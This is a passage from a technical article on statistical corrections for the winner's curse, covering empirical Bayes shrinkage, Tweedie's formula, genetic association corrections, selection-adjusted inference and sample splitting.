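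This excess grows as the group shrinks, roughly in inverse proportion to its size. Efron puts it at about 0.08 with 150 scores. By the same rule, the excess would cancel the benefit of the extra flexibility at around 100 scores, and linear shrinkage would do as well. A ranking of thirty AI models has far fewer scores than that. The threshold depends on the example, though, and in a smoother one Efron got useful results from as few as 15 other scores.

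The most flexible form of g-modelling is nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation, which uses whichever of all possible priors makes the scores most probable. That prior always puts all its probability on a handful of values. For the two blocks, the values were −1.25, 1.15 and 2.40. With that prior, the estimate for a score of 5 is 2.37, which is almost exactly right.

The spikes appear even when the true distribution is smooth. Efron drew 3,200 true values from a smooth, single-peaked distribution, and a nearly unrestricted fit again put almost all of its probability on three points. The fit's average error was slightly lower than that of a smooth prior, but taken literally, it means each item can have only one of three true values. Efron considers this acceptable for reducing the total error but unattractive for inferences about a single item, such as the winner.

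### What the tail of the prior implies

The correction to an extreme score depends on how quickly the density of scores falls there, which depends on the upper tail of the prior. The table shows how much Tweedie's formula subtracts from a high score under four priors, with a noise standard deviation of 1.

| Prior | Subtracted from a score of 5 | Subtracted from a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, nothing above 2.7 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
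| Normal, mean 0 and variance 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper tail falling as 1/μ² | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |

With a light tail such as the normal, the correction grows with the score, so a winner far above the rest drops the most. With an exponential tail, every high score drops by the same amount. Efron and Morris's rule for the batters, which moved no average by more than one noise standard deviation, has a similar effect. With a heavy tail, the correction shrinks toward zero as the score grows, so the most extreme scores barely change.

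Statisticians call this last property tail-robustness. *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* (2019) defines it to mean that the gap between the estimate and the observation goes to zero as the observation grows. This is hard to achieve for counts because the prior's tail has to be about as heavy as that of an improper prior, which has an infinite total and so isn't a real probability distribution.

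Reasonable methods can estimate different tails from the same data. *Empirical Bayes for Large-scale Randomized Experiments* (2020) fits two priors to data from Amazon. One is a mixture of three normal distributions, and the other comes from a more flexible method and has heavier tails. The mixture shrinks the estimates much more strongly, so the choice of prior affects how much an analyst should believe the results of the most successful experiments.

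### Where the scores run out

The tail by definition contains few scores, so an analyst has little data for estimating it. Efron's estimates for the prostate genes imply that a bin near zero holds about 110 genes, while a bin near 4 holds fewer than one on average. At a score of 5.29, the slope depends mostly on the shape of the curve the analyst chose.

Slopes are also harder to estimate than heights. Some butterfly data in Efron's 2019 paper make this easy to see. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet reported on two years of trapping in Malaya, with 118 species caught once, 74 caught twice, and so on up to 3 species caught 24 times. Robbins had a version of Tweedie's formula for counts like these. For an item with count x,

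posterior mean = (x + 1) × f(x + 1) / f(x),

where f(x) is the proportion of items with that count. For species caught once, the estimate is 2 × 74/118, or about 1.25. This rests on nearly 200 species and seems sensible. At the other end, Corbet caught 10 species 20 times, 11 species 21 times, 5 species 22 times, and 3 species each 23 and 24 times. The formula then gives 23.1 for species caught 20 times, 10.0 for 21, 13.8 for 22 and 24.0 for 23.

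Efron fitted a smooth curve to all the counts, and the fit was excellent by the usual statistical test. But the formula turned small bumps in the curve into large waves in the estimates at the upper end. Modelling the prior removed the waves. *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (2025) notes that Robbins's formula can perform very well after some adjustments, including one that forces the estimates to rise with the count.

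Average error can hide this problem. With normal noise, an error in the slope changes the estimate by σ² times that error. The excess squared error over the group is therefore σ⁴ times the average squared error of the slope, where the average weights each region by the number of scores in it. Efron points out that errors near the extremes add little to such a total. The excess in the two-block example is 0.0184, but the estimate for the top item could still be poor.

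Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) raise a more basic objection in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*. Tweedie's formula holds when f is the distribution produced by adding noise to draws from some prior. A curve fitted to a histogram may not be such a distribution. If it isn't, the corrected score is not the posterior mean under any prior, and the usual theorems about posterior means don't apply to it.

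The posterior mean rises with the score at a rate equal to the posterior variance divided by σ². A variance can't be negative, so the corrected score must never fall as the raw score rises. This rules out some of these curves, including every fourth-degree polynomial for log f. For f to be a density, the polynomial has to fall at both ends, so the correction eventually grows with the cube of the score and makes the estimate fall as the score rises. The same argument rules out every polynomial of degree above two, which leaves only the quadratic and hence the normal prior.

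The practical effect of this is less clear. Efron has also analysed the prostate data with a fourth-degree polynomial, which matches no prior, and the estimate for gene 610 was 4.03 instead of 4.09. The curve goes wrong at scores more extreme than any gene's. Polson and colleagues accept that the fitted curve works well where scores are plentiful, but they expect it to fail in the tails and among sparse signals, where people most want shrinkage to help.

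They object to the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate for a different reason. It is a real prior, but its highest spike can't lie beyond the range of the observed scores, and the number of spikes grows only with the logarithm of the number of scores. They therefore consider it inadequate for judging extreme items.

One recommended choice is the horseshoe prior, in which each true value is normal with mean zero and its own standard deviation, λτ. Each item has its own λ, all items share τ, and both have heavy-tailed half-Cauchy distributions. This prior pulls small scores almost to zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged. It suits problems like the prostate study, where most true values are zero and a few are large.

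But the horseshoe's heavy tail is also an assumption, and it favors the highest scores. In the two-block example, barely shrinking a score of 5 would make the estimate about two units too high. The objection to fitted curves is mathematically sound, but it doesn't follow that a heavy tail is the safer choice for someone worried about overstatement.

Polson and colleagues also object that empirical Bayes uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to apply it. The intervals around the estimates are too narrow because they ignore uncertainty about the prior. In Efron's example with a normal prior, 20 items and a reliability of one half, allowing for that uncertainty makes the interval for an item with a score of 3 22% wider. The problem is smaller in large groups. In Efron's smooth example, a similar allowance widened the estimated prior by 27% with 50 scores, by 6% with 200, and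 not at all with 800 or more. Polson and colleagues describe a drug-safety method with thousands of drug–event pairs, for which a full Bayesian analysis gives nearly identical answers.

### Using what is known about each item

The standard formula uses one density f and one noise variance for the whole group, so it leaves out anything else known about the items, such as which batters are pitchers.

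Analysts often handle unequal noise by dividing each score by its standard error and treating the ratios as equally noisy. The prostate scores are such ratios, so the 4.09 for gene 610 is a corrected test statistic, not a difference in gene activity. Banerjee and colleagues argue that this division discards useful information. They also identify a second winner's curse, which arises when analysts estimate each item's noise. In a large group, the smallest noise estimates tend to be too small by luck, so those items look more precise than they are and get too little shrinkage. Their method therefore shrinks the scores and the noise estimates together.

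Sugasawa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Tweedie's Formula*, extend the formula to covariates, which are other facts known about each item. If x stands for an item's covariates, then

posterior mean = z + σ² × (slope of log f(z | x) at z),

where f(z | x) is the density of scores among items with the same x. The derivation is the same as before, with a prior that may depend on x. Each item can also have its own noise variance.

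The difficulty is that the binning procedure no longer works, because there may be only one item with a given x. Sugasawa and Zhao avoid the density altogether and estimate the slope directly. Write s for a candidate slope function and s₀ for the true one. Integration by parts, which also underlies the James–Stein proof, gives

average of (s − s₀)² = average of (s² + 2s′) + a constant,

where s′ is the rate at which s changes with the score. The constant doesn't depend on the candidate, so an analyst can compare candidates without knowing s₀. Sugasawa and Zhao build s as a weighted sum of simple functions of the score and the covariates. The best weights then come from one set of linear equations, with a penalty on large weights that cross-validation selects.

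When the slope is linear in the score and the covariates, the method shrinks each item towards a regression line, as in Efron's kidney example. Extra terms let the line bend and the amount of shrinkage vary. In simulations and on gene-activity measurements from airway cells, the method improved the estimates and the intervals around them when covariates had nonlinear effects or noise was unequal.

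The method also gives a posterior variance, σ² + σ⁴s′. The fitting doesn't guarantee that this is positive, and when it isn't, Sugasawa and Zhao replace it with a small positive number. A slope that implies a negative variance matches no possible prior, so the objection that Polson and colleagues raise still applies when covariates are added. Covariates also don't add scores where there are none, so if only a few items resemble the winner, the slope at its score still depends on the functions the analyst chose to fit.

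## Corrections for genetic effects that pass a significance threshold

The prostate study had no second sample to check the estimate for gene 610 against, but many genetic studies do. In a genome-wide association study, researchers measure a trait such as height in thousands of people and test whether it is associated with each of a million or more genetic variants, places where people's DNA commonly differs. They report the variants whose p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if the variant had no effect, is below a strict threshold, usually 5 × 10⁻⁸. Luck helps variants pass, so the reported effects tend to be too large. Researchers often measure the reported variants again in a second group of people who weren't part of the selection. This makes genetics one of the few fields where people routinely check corrections for the winner's curse against new data.

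As with the prostate genes, each score is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. The usual threshold is 5.45 in either direction. Multiplying a corrected score by the standard error gives the corrected effect estimate.

### Dividing by the chance of passing

Suppose a variant scores 5.60, just past the threshold. Ordinarily, the likelihood of a true value μ is the density of the noise at 5.60 − μ, which is highest at μ = 5.60. But nobody would have reported this variant if it had failed. Ghosh, Zou and Wright (2008), in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans*, allow for this by dividing the density by the chance of passing:

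L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)].

In the conditional likelihood, z is the score, c is the threshold, φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below x.

Dividing the density by the chance of passing raises L far more for small true values than for large ones. If μ is 5.45, the density is 0.39 and the chance of passing is one half, so L is about 0.8. If μ is 0.5, the density is only 9.0 × 10⁻⁷, but the chance of passing is even smaller, 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, so L is 2.4.

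Ghosh and colleagues propose three estimates from this curve. For a score of 5.60, its highest point is at about 0.5, its mean is 2.6, and the average of those two is 1.5. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* (So, Yip and Sham, 2010) explains the first two. The highest point is the true value for which passing variants would have an average score equal to the observed one. The mean is the posterior mean under a flat prior, which treats all true values as equally common. The highest point has the smaller squared error when the true value is near zero, and the mean has the smaller squared error when the true value is further away, so the third estimate is a compromise.

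The correction shrinks quickly as the score rises above the threshold. The curve peaks at 0.5 for a score of 5.60, 4.6 for a score of 6, and 6.8 for a score of 7.

### Corrections that use all the scores

The conditional likelihood treats each variant as if it were the only one in the study. Three other corrections also use the scores of variants that did not pass the significance threshold.

Empirical Bayes shrinkage applies Tweedie's formula to a curve fitted to the distribution of all the scores. In genetics, people inherit neighbouring variants together, so one real effect can produce a cluster of high scores, which may put a false bump in the fitted curve. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) tests several remedies. One makes the logarithm of the curve a straight line beyond the tenth-highest and tenth-lowest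 scores, and another forces the curve to keep falling towards the extremes.

Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse can predict signals*, start from p-values instead.

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply each by the number of variants and divide it by its rank. If a variant further down the list gets a smaller result, use that instead. This is the standard adjustment for controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.
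3. Find the score that corresponds to the adjusted p-value, and give it the original sign.

A score of 5.60 has a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. If it ranks first among a million variants, the adjusted p-value is 0.021 and the corrected score is 2.3. If it ranks thirty-third, the corrected score is 3.4. The method is justified by an analogy with shrinkage. Adjusting for multiple tests moves p-values towards one, which corresponds to moving scores towards zero, as shrinkage does. This analogy does not guarantee that the corrected score equals the posterior mean, so the method's accuracy has to be tested.

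The fourth correction, the bootstrap, estimates how much selection exaggerates effects by repeating the selection on resampled data. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* (Soave, Hayalioglu and Sun, 2025) describes the original version. An analyst draws people at random from the study, with replacement, and reruns the whole analysis on them. For each variant that passes the threshold, the analyst calculates how much larger its estimated effect is among the people drawn than among those left out. The average difference over many draws estimates the overstatement, which the analyst subtracts from the original estimate.

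That requires every participant's genetic data. Forde and colleagues devised a version that needs only the published estimates and standard errors.

1. Add fresh random noise to every score.
2. Rank the new scores. For the variant at each rank, record how far its new score exceeds its old one.
3. Fit a smooth curve to these excesses, with the original score at the same rank as the predictor.
4. Subtract the curve's value from each original score.

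This procedure treats the original scores as if they were true values, so the new scores contain two rounds of noise. As a result, the procedure corrects too little when every true value is zero. The excess at each rank would then average about 71% of the original score, so a score of 5.60 would become 1.6 instead of zero.

### The same score in a small study and a large one

The right discount for a score of 5.60 depends on how common large true scores are. Suppose that 1% of a million independent variants affect a trait, that together they account for 30% of its variation, and that their true scores are normally distributed. Larger studies have smaller standard errors, so the same effects have larger true scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 in a study of 30,000 people and 3 in a study of 300,000. Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule gives the correct discount for each study.

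| Estimate for a score of 5.60 | 30,000 people | 300,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean under the true prior | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Conditional likelihood, highest point | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional likelihood, mean | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Adjusted p-value | 2.3 | 4.2 |

For the last row, we assume that the variant ranks first in the small study and about 770th in the large one, roughly as expected. Empirical Bayes approximates the first row, with accuracy limited by its fitted curve.

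In the small study, few variants have true values near 5, so a score of 5.60 requires a lot of luck, and the mean of the conditional likelihood is almost exactly right. In the large study, many variants have true values near 5, and the same correction removes about five times too much, so the raw score would be much more accurate. The p-value method makes a smaller correction in the large study, but still too large a one. Bigdeli and colleagues also found in simulations that their estimates tend to be too low for variants with very small p-values. Their method still had lower squared error than its rivals in most settings, mainly because its estimates varied less.

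### Tests with a second sample

Forde and colleagues compared the methods on simulated studies of 30,000 or 300,000 people, with a million variants in correlated blocks. They also varied how much of the trait the variants explained and what share of variants had effects, which gave eight settings with 100 data sets each. Their main measure was the root-mean-square error over variants that passed the threshold. The bootstrap lowered this error by 15% on average, and the p-value method and the better versions of empirical Bayes performed similarly. The conditional likelihood usually raised it, especially in the large studies, because it over-corrected variants near the threshold. But it reduced average bias well in the small studies where 1% of variants had effects, which is consistent with the calculation above.

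They then used real data on body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes from UK Biobank, a British research database. For each trait they split about 333,000 people at random into two halves, selected variants in one half, and estimated the true effects in the other. Swapping the halves gave a second test. The second half's estimates are noisy too, so the researchers subtracted the average squared standard error from the average squared difference between the halves. The table gives the resulting error as a fraction of the error of the uncorrected estimates, so figures above 1 mean that the correction increased the error.

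| Method | BMI, first | BMI, second | Height, first | Height, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood, highest point | 2.57 | 1.09 | 3.22 | 1.98 |
| Conditional likelihood, mean | 1.09 | 0.44 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| Empirical Bayes, straight tails | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Adjusted p-values | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Bootstrap | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The bootstrap's average reduction over these four tests is about 40%. But the results in the bottom three rows are so close that Forde and colleagues leave the choice to personal preference. They warn that the original form of empirical Bayes sometimes failed to lower the highest scores at all on real data.

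The diabetes results show that corrections can fail when few independent variants pass the threshold. With one half of the data as the discovery sample, 31 variants passed, and 29 of them had larger effects in the other half, the opposite of the winner's curse. Every correction increased the error, and the p-value method nearly quadrupled it. With the halves swapped, 76 variants passed, all had smaller effects in the other half, and most corrections helped. After the researchers removed variants that largely duplicated one another, only two of the 31 and four of the 76 were left. A correction that is right on average can easily be wrong for two independent variants. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent signals past the threshold before relying on empirical Bayes, the bootstrap or the p-value method.

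At a much looser threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, every method beat the raw estimates in all six tests. The three methods that use all the scores cut the error by 65% to 70% on average. Many variants that pass such a threshold probably have no effect, so almost any shrinkage helps.

### Predicting how many findings will hold up

The conditional likelihood did much better in an older test. In *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, Palmer and Pe'er (2017) collected 332 papers on measurable traits such as height, of which 100 gave enough information to analyse. Those 100 papers reported attempts to replicate 1,652 independent findings in second samples, and 793 replicated at the 5% level. The number predicted from the published effects was 1,498. Replacing those effects with the values that maximize the conditional likelihood lowered the prediction to 888.

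Palmer and Pe'er traced the remaining gap between predicted and actual confirmations to two problems. Some papers reported a single maximum sample size although many variants had data from fewer people, and others looked for confirmation in people of a different ancestry. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected effects predicted 458 confirmations out of 707, and 457 occurred.

This agreement conflicts with the biobank results less than it seems to. The discovery samples in the 100 papers had about 18,000 people each, which is closer to the small study in the calculation than to the large one. A predicted total can also be right when the individual estimates are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

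Bigdeli and colleagues used a schizophrenia study in which 11 regions of the genome passed the threshold to predict which regions would pass in a study four times as large, where true scores should be twice as high. They named 46 regions, and 34 of them were among the 105 that the larger study reported. However, the larger study included the earlier participants, so some of the same luck helped both the prediction and the result.

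### Genes whose variants have opposite effects

Some variants are so rare that a study has too few carriers to test them individually. Researchers therefore pool the rare variants in a gene and test whether carriers of any of them differ from everyone else. This test gives one result for the whole gene, but researchers also want to know the effects of its individual variants. Grinde, Arbet and colleagues (2017), in *Illustrating, Quantifying, and Correcting for Bias in Post-hoc Analysis*, examined how these effects are overestimated when they are estimated in genes that passed the test. Soave and colleagues found that the effects can also be underestimated.

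The simulation generated a trait 2,000 times for 321 people, using real data on a gene with 11 rare variants, four of which affected the trait. In the first version all four raised the trait, and in the second three raised it and one lowered it. The gene passed if its p-value was below 0.05, which happened 528 times in the first version and 254 times in the second. The table gives the average estimated effect of each of the four variants when the gene passed.

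| True effect | All four raise the trait | One lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| 0.97 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 0.93, or −0.93 when reversed | 1.24 | −0.51 |

The reversed variant partly cancels the other three in the pooled test, so the gene is more likely to pass when noise makes that variant's effect look small. Among the passing genes, the variant's average estimated effect is only a little over half its true size. Shrinking all four estimates towards zero would improve the other three but make this one worse. With a different kind of test, which adds up squared associations so that opposite effects don't cancel, selection exaggerated the estimated effects of all four variants.

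The usual corrections worked fairly well for the gene's pooled effect. When all four variants raised the trait and the study had only a 26% chance of detecting the gene, the true pooled effect was 0.30 and the average estimate among passing genes was 0.67. The bootstrap reduced that average to 0.40 and the conditional likelihood reduced it to 0.36. Both corrections raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to about 0.25.

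### Records, selection rules and second samples

The three corrections that did best in the biobank tests need the scores of the items that lost. Palmer and Pe'er couldn't use such methods because some papers listed only one variant, and at least 58% of the papers they collected left out information needed to support their claims of replication. Details about noise also matter. When Palmer and Pe'er reran their analysis of the 39 good papers using each study's maximum sample size instead of the correct one for each variant, the predictions no longer matched the results. In any field, it takes little effort to record every score with its standard error, and the losers' scores may be impossible to reconstruct later.

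An analyst also needs to know the rule used to select the effects. The conditional likelihood can correct a single published result only if the threshold is known. The rare variants are a harder case because even the direction of the bias depended on the rule. Selection can also continue after the study ends. Papers in higher-impact journals confirmed more findings than their statistical power should have allowed, which Palmer and Pe'er interpret as publication bias.

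A second sample avoids most of these difficulties if it measures the same true value and is kept separate from the first. Many genetic studies average the two estimates to gain precision, which brings back part of the winner's curse. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, derived a way to combine the two samples without this bias. They also argue that in most applications an estimated effect is useful only after the finding has been replicated.

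Where no second sample exists, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, offer a partial substitute that splits each p-value in two. In the default version, one part is the square root of the p-value, and the other is that square root multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. A coin toss decides which part is used for selection and which for testing the selected items. If an item has no effect and its p-value is uniformly distributed, the two parts are independent, so selecting on one doesn't bias the test on the other. Splitting reduces power, however. For the variant with a score of 5.60, the square root of the p-value is about 0.00015, so its selection part would almost never pass the usual threshold. Analysts can put more of the information into selection, but that leaves less for the test.

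## Whether the posterior mean needs a further correction for selection

The conditional likelihood for a genetic variant depends on the threshold it had to pass. The posterior mean ignores the threshold, yet under the true prior it gave the right discount in both the small study and the large one. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether an analyst may ignore selection in this way, and much of the dispute is about how far the prior can be trusted.

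### Why selection drops out

In Bayesian inference, a posterior distribution already takes account of the data, so it is the same whether the analyst chose an item in advance or picked it for its high score. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994 and thought many people would find it unwelcome. Senn calls it Dawid's selection paradox in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), although it contains no contradiction.

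The proof is short. Suppose that the true values are independent draws from a known prior and that the noise is independent too.

1. The scores determine which item wins. Anyone who has all the scores learns nothing more from hearing that item i won, so the posterior for its true value stays the same.
2. The other items' scores contain no information about item i's true value. Its posterior therefore depends only on its own score.
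3. The winner's posterior mean is thus the ordinary posterior mean for its score, and its error averages zero over all the cases in which the item wins.

The formula for the posterior mean does not include the number of rivals. More rivals raise the top score, but linear shrinkage removes a fixed fraction of that score's distance from the mean, so a higher top score gets a larger correction.

Senn illustrates this with simulated groups of ten treatments. The true values have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, so the reliability is 0.2. In 500 groups Senn picked one treatment at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest score. A line predicting true values from scores had a slope of 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest scorers.

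Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, consider estimates that exceed a threshold in either direction. As the threshold rises, the raw estimates increasingly exaggerate the size of a given effect, but the bias in the size of the shrunk estimates disappears if the prior is normal and correct.

The proof fails if the selection used information that the analysis leaves out. Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, describes a scientist who takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten sets of 20, and reports the highest of the ten averages. All ten averages have the same true value, so a reader who sees only the highest has to allow for the selection. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, make the same distinction for companies that run experiments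 on their products. A company that tests many different changes and launches the successful ones needs no adjustment beyond the prior, but it does need one if it tests a single change many times and counts only the successful tests. A developer who runs one model through a test ten times and publishes the best run also needs this further adjustment.

### What a wrong prior does to the winner

Suppose ten options are scored with noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst assumes that their true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst therefore halves every score. The table shows the average result for the winner when the true values have a different variance.

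| Actual variance of true values | Winner's score | Shrunk score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 1.54 | 2.31 |

For an option named in advance, the shrunk score would have been right on average in all three rows. For the winner, it is 0.77 too high in the first row and 0.77 too low in the last. With a thousand options instead of ten, both errors grow to about 1.6. Having more options therefore makes the errors larger when the prior is wrong, though it doesn't matter when the prior is right. Dawid made this point in a comment accompanying Senn's 2013 article, warning that selection can "enormously" inflate the sensitivity of Bayesian inference to the prior.

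Senn explains the paradox by the amount of information in the prior. An analyst who specifies a normal distribution with a known mean and variance is claiming to know as much as someone who has seen thousands of true values without any noise. Few analysts know that much, but those who did would learn almost nothing from nine more noisy scores.

A partial remedy is to treat the group's mean as unknown. In Senn's example, the top treatment scores 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is 0.5. Under a fixed prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean for the top treatment is 2, however many others there are. If the treatments belong to one chemical class with an unknown mean, and only a tenth of the prior variance lies within the class, the posterior mean is 1.53 with five treatments and 1.34 with a hundred. It falls because the others' lower scores reduce the estimated class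 mean. If four fifths of the variance lies within the class, the posterior mean rises above 2. Scores from a single class provide little evidence about which split is right.

Empirical Bayes gives the winner no special treatment, so any error in the estimated prior reaches the winner in full.

### Guarantees that hold whatever the true values are

The alternative is to use no prior. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) construct estimates of the winner's true value that are equally likely to be too high or too low, and intervals that contain that value at least 95% of the time. Both properties hold whatever the candidates' true values are, provided that the noise is normal with known variance.

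Their conditional method resembles the conditional likelihood from genetics, with the runner-up's score as the threshold. When the scores are independent, it works as follows.

1. Take a candidate for the winner's true value. Given that the item won, its score follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's score.
2. Calculate the chance that a draw from this distribution is at least as high as the winner's actual score.
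3. The estimate is the candidate for which that chance is 50%. The ends of the 95% interval are the candidates for which it is 2.5% and 97.5%.

If the winner scores 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the uncorrected interval runs from about 1 to 5. The corrected results depend heavily on the runner-up's score.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
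| 2 | 2.7 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 | −34 to 4.0 |

The correction vanishes when the lead is clear. It becomes almost useless in a near tie, because a score just above the cut-off suggests that the true value is low but barely indicates how low. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) note in an earlier version of the paper that the intervals it produces have infinite average width.

Projection, a simpler method, widens the interval around every option until all the intervals contain their true values at once with 95% probability. The winner's interval then contains its true value with at least 95% probability, whichever option wins. With independent scores, the interval extends 2.24 noise standard deviations either side of the score for two options, 2.80 for ten and 3.28 for fifty, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. It stays this wide even when the winner is far ahead and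 needs no correction.

Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid in most cases. It starts with a projection interval at a stricter level, such as 99.5%, and applies the conditional method only to true values inside it. In the near tie above, that would stop the interval at about zero instead of −34. The hybrid has a weaker guarantee, because its interval is correct 95% of the time on average over the options that might win but can do badly in the rare cases when a poor option wins. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to the rest of a league table, where the scores at the bottom tend to be too low.

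### Job training and neighbourhoods

JOBSTART was a randomized trial of job training for American high-school dropouts, run at 13 sites in the 1980s. At the San Jose site, trainees earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. None of the other 12 sites had a statistically significant effect. The government then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where trainees earned $1,135 less than the control group, with a standard error of $1,315.

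This looks like a textbook winner's curse. In simulations based on the trial, Andrews and colleagues found that the raw estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time, and that the usual 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But when they applied the conditional and hybrid corrections to the actual data, the results hardly changed, because San Jose was so far ahead. The winner's curse alone can't explain the failure to replicate. The centre had also done well in a separate trial, which suggests that it really was exceptional. (The original data no longer exist in usable form, so the standard errors rest on restrictive assumptions.)

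The corrections mattered more in a second application, to neighbourhoods in the 50 largest American commuting zones. Andrews and colleagues selected the neighbourhoods with the best estimated prospects for children from poor families. They then estimated how many percentile points higher those children's adult incomes would be there than in the neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers already lived.

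| Method | Average estimate | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Empirical Bayes with a normal prior, the method originally used with the underlying estimates, reduced the winner's curse in simulations based on the same data but did not remove it. Its intervals contained the true value between 1% and a little over 80% of the time, depending on the commuting zone, and did worse on average where the normal distribution fitted badly. This is strong evidence against trusting such intervals for winners. It is weaker evidence against the point estimates, since the 2021 version found that neither the empirical Bayes estimates nor the corrected ones were clearly better.

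### Sample splitting

An analyst can avoid most of these methods by using one half of the data to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its true value. Because the second half was not used to pick the winner, the estimate is unbiased and the usual confidence interval is valid, without a prior or an adjustment for the runner-up.

Splitting the data makes both the estimate and the choice worse, because each uses only half of it. The estimate's interval is about 1.4 times as wide. For the choice, suppose the true values of two options differ by one standard deviation of the noise in a full-data score. Compared with always picking the better option, picking the higher scorer loses an average of 0.24 standard deviations with the full data and 0.31 with half. In the JOBSTART simulations, splitting reduced the average effect of the chosen site by over 25%.

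Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The analyst picks an option using the first half of the data and estimates its value on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. If the analyst picks a different option in each half, the average combines two options and may not describe the one finally adopted. Andrews and colleagues also point out that the first half still contains information about the option picked from it, and that methods that use this information give more precise results than ordinary splitting.

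### Intervals around shrunk estimates

Another option is to keep the shrunk estimate and widen its interval to allow for a wrong prior. Under a normal prior, the 95% interval extends 1.96σ√B either side of the posterior mean, where σ² is the noise variance and B the reliability. If the true values have the assumed mean and variance but some other distribution, the average squared error of linear shrinkage is still Bσ², because it depends only on the mean and variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/1.96² of the items, or 26%, can then lie outside their intervals, so the average coverage could fall to 74% but no lower.

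Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, use a larger multiplier to restore average coverage to 95% whatever the distribution of true values. At a reliability of 0.5, their interval extends about 1.63σ each way, compared with 1.39σ for the normal-prior interval and 1.96σ for the raw one. The larger multiplier therefore gives up less than half of the reduction in width that shrinkage provides.

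*Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) uses a second, possibly biased data source to shrink subgroup results from a randomized trial, and tests similar intervals. Across 1,000 samples drawn from the trial, average coverage stayed above 95%, and the intervals were 15% to 50% shorter than those from the trial data alone.

But this guarantee, which holds even if the prior for the group is wrong, is an average over all the items. Coverage can be lower for some subgroups, and the method doesn't guarantee any coverage for the top-scoring item. For example, at a reliability of 0.5, if an item's true value lies four noise standard deviations above the group mean, its shrunk score is two noise standard deviations too low on average, and the robust interval contains the true value only 23% of the time.

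### Three questions about a winner

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) argues that people who correct for the winner's curse are often estimating different things. Some want the true value of the chosen option, some want the true value of the best available option, and others want the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. If the winner scores 11 but is worth 8, and the best option is worth 10, the score is 3 too high for the winner and 1 too high for the best option, and the regret is 2. The regret always equals the first error minus the second, so a correction that gives the right value for the best option is too small for the chosen one whenever the choice was wrong.

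Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments that had two options and 20 to 100 people, running each setting 20,000 times. They measured the gap between the options in standard deviations of individual outcomes. The table lists the methods they recommend for the lowest bias on the first two questions and the lowest regret on the third. The bootstrap repeats the selection on resampled data, as it does in genetics.

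| Gap between options | Value of the chosen option | Value of the best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Always zero |
| 0.2 or 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected scores |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected score | Uncorrected score | Uncorrected scores |

Cross-fitting is much less attractive when the aim is a small squared error, because its estimates vary more. Berman and colleagues propose a method for constructing intervals, which had close to 95% coverage in all their settings. They found the hybrid intervals of Andrews and colleagues stable but often wider than necessary.

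Two options are a poor test of empirical Bayes because two scores provide little information about the prior. A second simulation used up to ten versions of a web page, with settings taken from experiments on the testing platform Optimizely. Shrinkage towards the group mean had the lowest squared error when there were few versions, but the bootstrap did better as the number grew. Uncorrected scores again gave the lowest regret throughout.

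### Correcting a report and improving a choice

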